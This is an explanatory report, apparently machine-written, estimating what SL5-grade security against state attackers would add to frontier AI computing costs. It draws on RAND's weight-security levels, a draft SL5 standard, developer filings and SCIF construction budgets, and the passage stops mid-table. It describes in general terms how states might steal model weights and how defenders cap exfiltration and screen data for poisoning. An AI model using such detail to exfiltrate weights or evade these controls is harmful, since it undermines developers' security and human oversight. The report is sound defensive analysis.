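# What defense-grade security would add to the cost of frontier AI computing

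## What counts as security overhead, and the compute budgets it is compared with

Companies train and run the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, in data centers that hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Defense-grade security means protecting those data centers and the models inside them well enough to hold off the best-resourced state intelligence services, which is roughly the standard governments apply to their own classified systems. Commercial firms seldom plan for such attackers. Doing so would make computing more expensive, because it would require hardened buildings, guards, vetted staff, isolated networks and protections that may slow the chips down.

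No itemized estimate of the full cost of defense-grade security appears to be public. People who discuss the cost usually give it as a percentage of compute spending, meaning what a developer pays for the computing it uses to do research, train models and serve them to customers. The percentage depends on which security costs they include and which compute budget they divide by, and the choice of budget alone can change the result more than a hundredfold.

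### Model weights and the states that might want them

A trained model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its tasks well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the research organization RAND (2024), concentrates on the weights because they are the end product of the expensive chips, data and engineering refinements that go into building a model. A rival would need all of these to reproduce the weights independently, but a thief needs only enough chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, or basic design, which it might be possible to infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), whereas training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

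A stolen copy also appeals to a state because it comes without the developer's usage limits and monitoring. The state can then use the model in ways the developer would refuse, including in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and nobody can recall the copy. Such leaks have already happened to one leading model and possibly a second, according to RAND's researchers.

Frontier weights take up terabytes of storage, which helps defenders because a bulk copy is easier to notice or block than the theft of an architecture, which an engineer can memorize. According to *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights published by FAR.AI, researchers still sometimes keep weights on laptops and other office hardware, but developers will probably confine them to data centers. The more they do so, the more of the cost of protecting weights will go to securing those sites.

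The attackers are large organizations. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to press reports that RAND cites, and the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, plus $2.6 billion for training. Remarks by a director of the FBI implied that China employs more than 175,000 hackers. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. Such agencies reuse the tools they develop, so each additional operation costs them far less than building the capability did. A defender therefore cannot base a security budget on what a break-in would cost an attacker starting from nothing.

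### Five levels of protection

The RAND team interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies to work out what protection model weights need. It listed 38 attack methods that could help someone reach the weights, from password guessing to bribery and armed break-in. The team sorted attackers into five numbered classes by resources and skill, and estimated which methods each class could carry out. Each Security Level (SL) is the protection needed against the attacker class with the same number.

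SL1 stops amateurs. The reference attacker is one person with general computer-security skills, a few days and up to about $1,000 to spend. An average technology company with widely available defenses already meets this level.

SL2 stops professionals who are looking for easy targets. The attacker at this level is a single capable hacker who works for several weeks with a budget of up to $10,000.

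SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders. The benchmark attacker is a team of about ten experienced people with several months and up to $1 million, but the class includes disgruntled employees and terrorist groups as well as criminal hackers. The specialists generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

SL4 stops the standard operations of leading state agencies. RAND considers such an operation equivalent to about a hundred people from a range of professions working for a year with up to $10 million and existing state infrastructure.

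SL5 is meant to stop the operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. Each such operation has something like a thousand people, several years, a budget of up to $1 billion, and expertise years ahead of anything public. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which turns the label into requirements for AI data centers, defines SL5 as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" such operations. The cautious wording is justified because RAND's researchers assume that the most capable states have attack methods no outside expert knows about. Spending on SL5 would therefore provide strong security but could not guarantee that an attack would fail.

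The scale grades attackers by their budgets and doesn't price defenses. An attacker at the fifth level may spend a hundred times as much as one at the fourth, but the scale doesn't imply that defending costs a hundred times as much. Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably out of reach for the first three classes of attacker but feasible for the fourth or fifth, so a developer moving up from SL3 has to start paying for defenses against them. The specialists also disagreed most about what the top two classes can do, especially about eavesdropping on stray signals from equipment and access to large stocks of undiscovered software flaws. A developer that assumes attackers are more capable in either area will buy more defenses and pay more to reach the same level.

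### Overhead, fixed costs and annualized costs

Security overhead is the extra cost of reaching a given level, beyond what the developer would have spent anyway. Dividing a year of it by a year of compute spending gives the overhead share:

overhead share = annual security overhead ÷ annual compute spending

The word "extra" makes this a marginal cost. Suppose a site would spend $40 million a year on security anyway, and a program to reach SL5 raises the total to $240 million. The overhead is the additional $200 million. Both the total and the overhead are correct figures, but an estimate is hard to compare with others unless it is clear which one it gives. The overhead also depends on the baseline, which can change. Developers have commercial reasons to guard their models, and a company that has already paid for SL3 has less left to buy than one starting from SL1. If developers raise their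 ordinary security over the next few years, the overhead of SL5 will fall even though the finished site costs the same.

Some security costs stay about the same however much computing a developer runs. Designing a secure system, writing its software and staffing a team that hunts for intruders are mostly of this kind. Other costs grow with the computing: extra hardware in every rack, for instance, or a protection that slows every chip by some percentage. If *F* is the fixed cost per year, *C* is annual compute spending and *s* is the scaling cost per dollar of compute, then

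overhead share = *F* ÷ *C* + *s*

As *C* grows, the first term approaches zero and the share approaches *s*. With an illustrative fixed cost of $500 million and scaling cost of 2 percent, the overhead share is about 9 percent for a developer that spends $7 billion a year on compute and a little over 3 percent for one that spends $40 billion. Real costs rise in steps as a developer adds sites, because some costs, such as a guard force or a perimeter fence, are fixed only for a single site. A developer with ten sites pays for them ten times.

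Buildings and equipment raise another difficulty, because the developer pays for them at the start and uses them for years. An annualized cost spreads the purchase over its useful life and includes the cost of financing. The usual method multiplies the purchase price by a capital recovery factor, which for an interest rate *r* and a life of *n* years is

*r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

At an interest rate of 8 percent, $100 million spent on walls and doors that last 15 years has an annualized cost of $11.7 million (a factor of 0.117). The same amount spent on network equipment that the developer will replace along with the chips after five years has an annualized cost of $25 million (a factor of 0.250). Dividing the price by the years of use would give only $6.7 million and $20 million, because it leaves out the cost of capital. A dollar of construction therefore adds about half as much to the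 annual cost as a dollar of short-lived hardware. Comparing the full $100 million with a single year of compute spending would overstate the burden by a factor of four to nine.

### The yearly cost of a large site

The research group Epoch AI uses the same method in a public model of what an AI data center costs its owner. The modeled site belongs to a large US cloud company, has one gigawatt of capacity for computing equipment and draws all its power from the grid. It contains Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems, cabinet-sized racks that hold 72 AI chips each, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The site costs about $8.5 million per megawatt a year, or $8.5 billion a year in total. An earlier version of the model, for a site a tenth of the size with an older generation of chips, gave $10.8 million per megawatt a year. The recovery factors are 0.24 for servers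 and networks and 0.13 for buildings, close to those in the example above.

Most of the money goes on computing equipment. Epoch AI's total of $8.5 billion a year rises to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. At 8 percent interest, equipment that lasts three years costs about 39 percent of its purchase price each year, compared with 24 percent in the $8.5 billion total. The extra $4.5 billion therefore corresponds to equipment worth roughly $30 billion, and the seven-year figure gives about the same amount. At 24 percent, that equipment costs some $7.2 billion a year, or 85 percent of the total. This result is rough and probably a little high, because the three-year and seven-year totals are rounded.

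Construction budgets suggest a somewhat lower share. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an Investing.com article on research by the brokerage Bernstein, puts mechanical and electrical systems at close to a third of the cost of building and equipping a site. If nearly all the rest is computing equipment, Epoch AI's factors imply that it accounts for almost 80 percent of annual capital costs and around 70 percent of total annual costs, including running costs.

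Electricity costs about $590 million a year, or 7 percent of the total, if, as Epoch AI assumes, the equipment draws 71 percent of its rated power on average, cooling and other losses add 14 percent, and power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The remainder, roughly 10 to 25 percent, covers the building, substations, fiber connections, land, staff, maintenance, taxes and water.

| Part of a one-gigawatt site | Approximate cost per year | Share of $8.5 billion |
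|---|---|---|
| Servers and networks | $6 billion to $7.2 billion | 70% to 85% |
| Building, substations, fiber, land, staff, maintenance, taxes, water | $0.7 billion to $1.9 billion | 8% to 23% |
| Electricity | $0.6 billion | 7% |

If the building and its utilities account for 15 percent of the annual cost, a security design that makes them 20 percent more expensive adds 3 percent to the total. But a protection that reduces the site's useful computing by 5 percent wastes 5 percent of the whole annual cost, including the cost of the chips.

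Newer chips make a site more expensive. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, expects a one-gigawatt site with Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems to cost up to $47 billion to build, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The site would hold up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, or about $32 billion of the total. Foxconn expects power to cost $1.3 billion a year, more than twice the amount calculated from Epoch AI's inputs. At Foxconn's prices and with Epoch AI's recovery factors, the site would cost about $11 billion a year before staff, maintenance and taxes. A fixed security cost would be a smaller share of that site's cost than of the cost of the site Epoch AI modeled.

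The assumed life of the chips has a similar effect. Security that costs $400 million a year is 5.7 percent of a site cost of $7 billion a year, but only 3.1 percent if a shorter chip life raises the annualized cost of the same site to $13 billion. The gap narrows if much of the security hardware wears out with the chips, because the annualized cost of security then rises too.

Few developers pay an owner's costs for their computing. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, rents SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to the website anintent, which cites CNBC and SpaceX's prospectus. That is $15 billion a year for one facility. The rent includes the landlord's profit and any security the landlord already provides. A tenant calculating security spending as a share of total cost therefore divides by a larger total than the owner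 would, and may count less security spending.

### What developers spend in a year

The best figures for a whole developer come from Anthropic, which filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, on October 26, 2026. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025. An amended filing a week later added the third quarter. The research firm Sacra puts the expense for that quarter at $9.863 billion, more than for the previous six months, and the nine-month total at $18.808 billion. A full year at the third-quarter rate would cost about $39 billion.

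Epoch AI estimated from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and other research computing and $2.7 billion on inference (running finished models for customers). The total of $6.8 billion fits the later accounts fairly well. Anthropic spent $4.381 billion in the first nine months of the year, including about $2 billion in the third quarter, so Epoch AI's estimate leaves about $2.4 billion for the fourth.

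The share of compute spending that goes to research has since grown. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimated that serving customers took less than a third of the first-half bill, or under $3 billion. Inference made up about 40 percent of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. Both splits are outside estimates, so the comparison is rough.

If a security program covers the machines that serve customers, the compute budget it is compared with should include those machines as well as research and training. Every serving machine holds the model weights and needs a connection to the outside world. RAND's researchers name this need for constant availability as one of the main limits on how far a developer can isolate its models.

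Prices distort the comparison as well. Anthropic said that $5.0 billion of its third-quarter computing came under short-term commitments, at significantly higher prices than its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That is half of the quarter's compute bill. When a developer rents chips in a hurry, its compute spending rises without adding any machines to protect, so security overhead falls as a share of that spending. Anthropic intends to replace this capacity with cheaper long-term sites of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If it succeeds, that share will rise.

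Anthropic has also signed contracts for much larger sums. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the commitments in the October filing at roughly $800 billion, and the amended filing a week later raised them to about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. These contracts run for many years, so their total is not comparable with one year of security spending. Rijo describes the horizon as two decades, which would average about $45 billion a year, though the payments will be uneven. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists about $161 billion of five-year leases on systems built around Google's own AI chips, or about $32 billion a year for those leases alone. Annual compute spending in the tens of billions of dollars is therefore likely to last.

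How much overhead a developer can afford also depends on its revenue. Parekh calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. A 5 percent overhead on compute would have cost nearly 13 cents per dollar of revenue in the first period and about 2.4 cents in the second.

OpenAI has published no comparable accounts, but Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including some $5 billion on research and development. Most of that $5 billion went to experiments and unreleased work rather than to the final training runs of the models OpenAI released.

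### A single training run, and one program against several budgets

People still most often cite the cost of the final training run as the cost of a model, as RAND did with GPT-4. That cost is small compared with a large developer's yearly budget. One example is a run of 10^26 arithmetic operations, the size above which California's SB 53, a 2025 AI safety law, counts a model as a frontier model.

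Turning operations into dollars takes two assumptions. The first is that a chip does about 10^15 useful operations a second. The chips in Epoch AI's model site have a rated peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 at the precision common in training, and large runs typically achieve something like 40 percent of the peak, so the figure is reasonable. The second is a price of $2.50 per chip-hour. If each chip needs about two kilowatts of a site's capacity, a gigawatt supports half a million chips, and Epoch AI's $8.5 billion a year works out at a little under $2 an hour for each. A price of $2.50 leaves some room for idle time and a provider's margin. Then

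10^26 operations ÷ 10^15 operations per second = 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 28 million chip-hours

28 million chip-hours × $2.50 ≈ $70 million

The run would cost $140 million at twice the price or half the efficiency. If the same half-million chips could all work on it without interruption, they would finish in a little over two days. The $70 million excludes earlier failed runs, experiments and salaries, so it is a poor measure of what the weights are worth to a thief.

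Now suppose that a security program costs $1 billion a year. The amount is hypothetical.

| Compute budget | Amount | $1 billion a year as a share |
|---|---|---|
| One training run of 10^26 operations | $0.07 billion | about 1,400% |
| Anthropic, research and training compute, 2025 (Epoch AI) | $4.1 billion | 24% |
| Anthropic, all compute, 2025 (Epoch AI) | $6.8 billion | 15% |
| One-gigawatt site, GB200 chips (Epoch AI) | $8.5 billion a year | 12% |
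| One-gigawatt site, Vera Rubin chips (Foxconn's prices) | about $11 billion a year | 9% |
| Anthropic, all compute, at the rate of the first half of 2026 | $17.9 billion a year | 5.6% |
| Anthropic, all compute, at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 | $39.5 billion a year | 2.5% |

The same program costs fourteen times as much as the training run, but only one-fortieth of Anthropic's current annual compute bill. Its share of Anthropic's compute spending would have fallen from 15 percent in 2025 to 2.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, even if the security had not changed. This calculation treats all of the program's costs as fixed, but the part that scales with computing would have grown along with the bill.

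The cost of one site's walls, guards and equipment is best compared with the yearly cost of that site. The cost of a company-wide program is best compared with the company's whole compute bill, because charging it all to one of several sites would make that site look far more expensive than it is. The cost of a single training run is the right comparison only for a small developer that trains one such model a year and does little else. That developer could not afford a $1 billion program, even though the same sum looks modest relative to Anthropic's finances.

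The percentage also depends on how the security cost is spread over time. If the $1 billion were a single payment for long-lived construction, multiplying it by Epoch AI's factor of 0.13 would give an annual cost of $130 million, or 0.3 percent of compute spending at Anthropic's third-quarter rate.

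## What the SL5 requirements would oblige a developer to buy

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose version 0.1 came out in March 2026, is the most detailed public list of what SL5 would involve. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit led by Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, produced it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. About 100 engineers and security specialists from AI companies, government and data center operators contribute to the technical work. The acknowledgments list the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, with a note that contributors don't necessarily endorse the contents.

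The assumed attacker is the thousand-person, $1 billion state operation that defines SL5. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. A developer that follows this plan pays for buildings and chips before it knows whether it will need them, but it can postpone some running costs, such as escorts and slower research, until it switches.

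Version 0.1 contains only requirements that take years to prepare. The task force wrote it as a set of changes to SP 800-53, the general catalog of security controls from the US standards agency NIST. SL5 would also need most of the controls in existing government baselines, such as the one the Department of Defense applies to cloud systems that hold secret information. Buying everything in the draft would therefore cost less than reaching SL5.

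Each company decides which of its models are dangerous enough to need SL5, and the draft calls these covered models. It also protects research and software that could help a rival build something similar. The draft's main use case is a company whose AI does most of its own research, so that the model is worth more inside the company than as a product. The protected network has no public-facing parts, so a developer that wanted to sell access to a covered model would have to serve it in some other way, and the draft doesn't provide one.

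### An isolated network

Staff develop, train and use covered models on the SL5 Network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The developer has to buy separate switches, storage and workstations, plus staging areas to hold incoming data until it is screened. Its researchers give up online tools and working from home. The network can span several sites, including city offices, but each must meet the same building rules.

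Links between sites need at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Both ends of a link need these devices, so each link takes at least four. The devices are available commercially, and the number needed depends on how many sites the developer connects rather than how many chips it runs. Government contractors can get devices certified to a higher standard by the National Security Agency (NSA), and the task force hasn't settled whether the commercial grade is good enough.

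The SL5 Network contains weight enclaves, which hold every system that handles the weights of a covered model. Only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed can run there, so researchers can't program interactively inside them. A hardware cap on outgoing bandwidth is meant to make stealing the weights impractically slow, even if nobody notices the attempt.

The task force has not yet set the cap. RAND (2024) did suggest a number for SL5: no more than 50 gigabytes a month should leave the isolated network in any form. That works out at

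50 × 10^9 bytes ÷ 2.6 million seconds ≈ 19,000 bytes per second

At about four bytes per token, a whole site could send out roughly 5,000 tokens of plain text a second. This may be enough for a research group that wants summaries and experiment plans, but it is far too little for a commercial service running on hundreds of thousands of chips. For commercial use, RAND proposes a sealed device that stores the weights and can only run or fine-tune the model. RAND's researchers knew of no existing version for AI.

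The cap also restricts training. Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and enclaves can't connect to each other directly. Sites that train one model together regularly exchange updates that can be as large as the model's weights, and at RAND's rate one terabyte would take 20 months to leave an enclave. The draft allows larger transfers on encrypted physical media, and the task force mentions carrying updates between sites once a day as a speculative option. Without such transfers, a developer must train each covered model at one site. A company that already has one very large site loses little, but one with chips spread across several states could lose much of the benefit of owning them.

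### Buildings and racks

All SL5 Network equipment must sit in Red Zones, which follow the US government's rules for SCIFs, the rooms and buildings where staff handle classified intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, sound-resistant shell. The rules forbid windows except where safety codes require them, and every pipe, duct and cable must enter without breaking the seal. Double-door entrances let people in a few at a time. Red Zones also need shielding and power filtering to TEMPEST standards, which guard against spying through stray signals.

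The alarm rules would require additional staff. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is in approved safes. Running servers can't go in a safe, so the 5-minute limit would probably apply, and the developer would then need guards on or very near the site.

The draft adds a second layer of shielding around racks in weight enclaves that process covered models. The enclosures must weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power, from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Every power cable, fiber and coolant pipe has to pass through the shield, and each rack takes about 280 kilowatts of site capacity, based on Foxconn's figure of 3,557 racks for a one-gigawatt site. The draft cites an NSA specification for such enclosures but no product built for racks like these. Each $100,000 in the price of an enclosure would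 add about $356 million to the cost of a site made up entirely of enclaves, or 1.1 percent of the price of the racks. The task force is still asking whether a weaker specification would be enough.

For its building rules, the draft cites the 2010 edition of the SCIF directive, which the US government revised in 2025. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) describes the revision as the largest in 15 years, with significant changes on radio-frequency and electromagnetic threats. The task force expects AI data centers to need their own version of the directive. More of the directive applies if the developer wants to prevent sabotage and the theft of research ideas, not only the theft of weights.

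### Chips that protect themselves

In an ordinary server, the main processor controls the AI chips and can read their memory, so an attacker who takes over the processor can reach the weights. The SL5 draft requires each AI chip in a weight enclave to have a root of trust, a protected circuit with a factory-installed key that lets the chip prove its identity and show which firmware it is running. The chip must also be able to block the main processor from accessing its memory, encrypt its links to other chips, reject unsigned code and resist physical tampering.

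No chip that the draft discusses meets the full list. Memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on the main processor, and chipmakers don't claim that their commercial designs resist physical attacks. Encrypted links are more developed, and VentureBeat has reported on rack-scale encryption for Nvidia's newer Rubin systems. But a large training run spans many racks, and encryption doesn't stop someone from opening a chip. Another unsolved problem is that an attacker might combine approved operations, each harmless alone, into a sequence that leaks the weights.

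These features have to be designed in before manufacturing begins, so a developer can't add them to chips it already owns. It has to persuade a supplier years ahead to include them, and then either pay for the design work or accept a higher price per chip. Any slowdown from the protections would add to the expense.

### Staff, suppliers and incoming data

The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Even the lowest involves a disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances, and the highest adds interviews, intensive monitoring, restrictions on later employment and a new check every 13 months. People at the highest level may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including the supplier's repair technicians, needs a constant escort.

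Staffing one post around the clock takes about five full-time employees, because a year has 8,760 hours and one person works around 1,800. The two-person rule doubles that to ten. Sites with more chips have more failures to repair and need more such posts, so staffing costs rise in steps as computing grows. The rules may also apply to researchers, because all the workstations on the SL5 Network are in Red Zones. Read literally, the draft requires either the highest vetting or a constant escort for every researcher who uses one.

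A developer may not be able to buy good enough staff vetting. Private companies can't search government intelligence files, and the task force doubts that private checks can keep out a state's agents. It suggests companies may need classified contracts or new laws. Privacy laws in California and Illinois could also limit how closely an employer monitors its staff.

The developer must keep an inventory of hardware suppliers, assess them continuously, extend its requirements to their subcontractors, and inspect critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests. The draft calls for several suppliers where possible, but few companies make leading AI chips. Training data and other outside files must also go through automated screening for content designed to corrupt a model, and people must review anything suspicious. The task force concedes that no current method catches a sophisticated attacker's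 work, so the cost of screening includes open-ended research.

### Fixed and scaling items

This report classifies the cost of each requirement as fixed or scaling according to what it depends on, such as the number of sites, racks or staff. The draft doesn't make this distinction.

| Requirement | What the developer buys or gives up | How the cost grows | Can it come later? | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
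| Isolated network | Separate equipment and staging areas; no online tools | Mostly fixed per site | Yes, with disruption | Yes |
| Weight enclaves | Bandwidth caps and code signing; no interactive coding or networked multi-site training | Equipment fixed per site; lost productivity scales | Hard if the chips are spread out | Mostly; no agreed cap |
| Paired encryptors | Four devices per link | Fixed per link | Yes | Yes |
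| Red Zones | Sealed, shielded, guarded space | In steps, with floor area | At high cost | Yes |
| Shielded racks | An enclosure for each enclave rack | With racks | Perhaps, when racks are replaced | Specification only |
| Self-protecting chips | Design work, higher prices, possible slowdown | With chips | No | In part |
| Vetting and two-person access | Investigators, escorts, extra shifts | With staff and repairs | Yes, but slowly | Private version only |
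| Screened suppliers | Audits and inspections; less choice | Audits fixed; inspections scale | For new purchases only | Yes, but few chip suppliers |
| Screened data | Software and reviewers; research | With incoming data | Yes | Not reliably |

The entries on timing explain why the task force began with these items. The think tank IAPS likewise argues in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that security features are simpler and cheaper to build in at the start, and that some can't be added later.

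The scaling costs apply only to protected computing. Suppose a fraction *a* of a developer's compute spending goes to machines in Red Zones, at an extra cost of *r* per dollar, and a fraction *b* goes to machines in weight enclaves, at a further cost of *w* per dollar. The scaling cost *s* from the overhead formula is then

*s* = *a* × *r* + *b* × *w*

With illustrative values of 80 percent in Red Zones at 1 cent and 30 percent in enclaves at a further 5 cents, *s* is 2.3 percent. If all the computing were in enclaves, *s* would be 6 percent. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and unreleased work. Experiments on less capable models can stay outside the enclaves, so *b* could be fairly low. Automated research would raise *b*, because a covered model that designs experiments all day has to run inside an enclave.

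### Neither document gives a price

Neither the SL5 draft nor RAND's 2024 study gives costs for the defenses it describes. The study does give prices for attackers' tools, such as $180 for a cable that can take control of a computer and $10,000 to $2.5 million for an undiscovered software flaw. The closest it comes to a security budget is the size of the security team, which is two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's headcount, whichever is larger, at SL3 and about 100 people at SL4. Assuming each of those 100 people costs $500,000 a year, the team would cost $50 million a year, or 0.1 percent of Anthropic's compute bill at its third-quarter rate. Security engineers are therefore unlikely to be the main expense for a large developer.

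RAND's benchmark for SL5 includes purchases missing from the draft's early list. It calls for multiple armed guards at all times, frequent (e.g. weekly) inspection of every device in the isolated network, and bodyguards for executives and people who handle sensitive material. Software must be written in-house or come from an exceptionally trustworthy source. The company also needs eight independent layers of security, each able to hold if all the others fail, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3. A production system that fails must stay down until staff can repair it without breaking a security rule.

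RAND's 2024 benchmarks focus on model weights. A later RAND report extends its security levels to algorithmic insights, the ideas that make training work better, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. To protect them too, as the SL5 draft intends, a developer has to secure its offices and staff as well as its data centers. The added cost depends more on the number of researchers than on the number of chips.

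In her 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. A company moving toward SL3 would have to buy the rest of SL3 and all of SL4 before the items specific to SL5.

### Disagreement about what is enough

RAND's specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3, and disagreed about the basics of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

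A developer that has reached SL3 needs to spend nothing more if the first group is right, and can't buy SL5 at any price if the second is, so averaging the two views would make no sense. An estimate can only give the cost of a particular list of measures, because nobody has established which list would keep a state out. One careful estimate could be several times another simply because it covers a different list.

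Specialists disagreed most sharply over measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some insisted that only a few dozen people at most should have access to the weights, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. They were just as divided over limits on output, which some considered extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would severely harm legitimate work. These restrictions are among the hardest measures to price, and the slower research they would cause is easy to leave out of a security budget.

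In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers can build SL5 sites today with proven technology, as long as the sites only run finished models. The design relies on strict partitions and on devices that let data flow in only one direction. It also requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. The two conclusions are compatible because the 2024 benchmark covered a company that also trains models and serves the public.

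The training sites and the chips are harder to secure, and outside funding might matter most there. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to develop the security measures that don't yet exist, which could move some of the fixed cost from developers to taxpayers.

### What existing data center standards leave out

A developer can't avoid these disputes by following an established standard. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) surveyed the most widely used standards and found that none was designed for AI training. Many of their controls still apply, but the standards are written for data centers where the important traffic enters and leaves the building and security devices can inspect it there. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between chips, at volumes those devices can't handle.

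Two of the gaps add items to the SL5 list. One is the management network, which administrators use to control servers and update firmware. An intruder there could spread across the whole cluster. The other is checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training in case of a failure. A checkpoint is as useful to a thief as the finished weights, so for a covered model the storage systems would have to go inside the weight enclave, with the same shielding and access rules as the chips. The foundation also found that standards outside the classified world rarely deal properly with stray signals. Until a dedicated standard exists, each developer has to pay to design its own controls, work that a common standard would let them share.

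The US government has started work on security guidance for AI data centers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), compares these data centers with the supercomputers for which NIST already has security guidance. It covers only the computing environment. A separate initiative will cover the building, site perimeter, power and cooling controls, suppliers and staff, which include many of the items a developer would need to price first. Speakers at a July workshop (NIST, 2026) presented the SL5 requirements, a RAND standard for SL3 and an adaptation of the SCIF rules for AI data centers, so the list of requirements is likely to change before anyone builds to it.

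The SL5 requirements are not compulsory yet. *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (American Security Project, 2026) recommends that the government designate AI data centers as critical infrastructure and set minimum standards for their cyber and physical security. Developers would then have to buy some of what SL5 requires even if they were not aiming for SL5.

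## Building and guarding a hardened data center

The hardened building is the easiest part of SL5 to price, because the US government has paid for SCIFs for decades and publishes many of its construction budgets. Those prices come mainly from offices and from two National Security Agency (NSA) data centers of about 60 megawatts each. An AI site can be more than ten times that size and holds far more expensive equipment, so a cost multiple that is accurate for a secure office can be far off for an AI data center.

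Many of the best figures date from 2011 and 2012. US consumer prices have risen by roughly half since then, so this section multiplies them by 1.5. Construction prices have risen faster, so a factor of 1.8 would also be defensible.

### What secure offices cost

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) gives budget planners a rule of thumb for the extra cost of building SCIF space, expressed as a multiple of the price per square foot of an ordinary government office building. For a SCIF of 50,000 square feet or more in the United States, the extra cost is 0.7 times that price, or 1.4 times if the space needs TEMPEST shielding. Small SCIFs cost more per square foot.

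The guidance adds a separate charge for security during construction, when cleared staff watch the builders. For a large SCIF, this charge is 0.8 to 1.3 times the ordinary price, depending on the threat and the shielding. A finished SCIF therefore costs 2.5 to 3.7 times as much as an ordinary office building of the same size.

Actual budgets suggest a smaller premium. In February 2011, the Department of Defense requested $7.6 million to build a 28,000-square-foot SCIF at Fort Gordon in Georgia, or $271 per square foot. In the same budget, it priced a Missile Defense Agency office building in Alabama, where construction costs are similar, at $179 per square foot. The SCIF was about 1.5 times as expensive per square foot, though the office building also contains some secure rooms, which narrows the gap. The Fort Gordon project needed another $13 million from other budgets for equipment, furniture,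 IT and security fittings. This exceeded the project's $11.3 million construction request, so a construction price alone can leave out much of the cost of security.

A more recent example is an operations building at the NSA's headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, with 760,000 square feet, all built to SCIF standards. The National Security Agency's *FY 2026 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2025) puts the cost at $751 per square foot. The Alabama offices would cost $320 to $380 per square foot after adjusting for inflation and Maryland's higher construction costs. The NSA building costs 2 to 2.4 times as much, close to the Corps' multiples for construction alone.

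The budget for that building includes $10 million for security labor, which covers clearances, escorts and the time builders lose to them. The Corps' lowest multiple for this labor, applied to the Alabama office price, would give $109 million even without adjusting for inflation. Either the multiple is too high for very large buildings or the NSA pays for most of this work from another budget.

Commercial prices for SCIFs vary widely. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives a range of $350 to $1,000 per square foot in 2025, and Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges* reported in March 2026 that construction often costs more than $500 per square foot. A Baltimore contractor told Construction Equipment Guide that a basic SCIF cost twice as much as ordinary offices, and that the most secure kind, a SCIF inside another SCIF, cost $300 per square foot,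 compared with $30 to $35 for ordinary offices. Those prices are old and undated, but the nearly tenfold difference shows how much the price depends on the specification.

### Two classified data centers

The most useful comparison is the High Performance Computing Center at Fort Meade, because its budget lists both the power capacity and the cost of individual security items. The Department of Defense requested $860.6 million for it in February 2011. The budget specified that the center be built as a SCIF and supply 60 megawatts to its computers. TechSpot reported a total of $895.6 million, which includes another $35 million for planning and design.

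Before contingency, supervision and design fees, construction came to $748.4 million:

| Part of the construction budget | Cost (2011) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical and mechanical systems, including the main power supply | $372 million | 50% |
| Building shells | $51 million | 7% |
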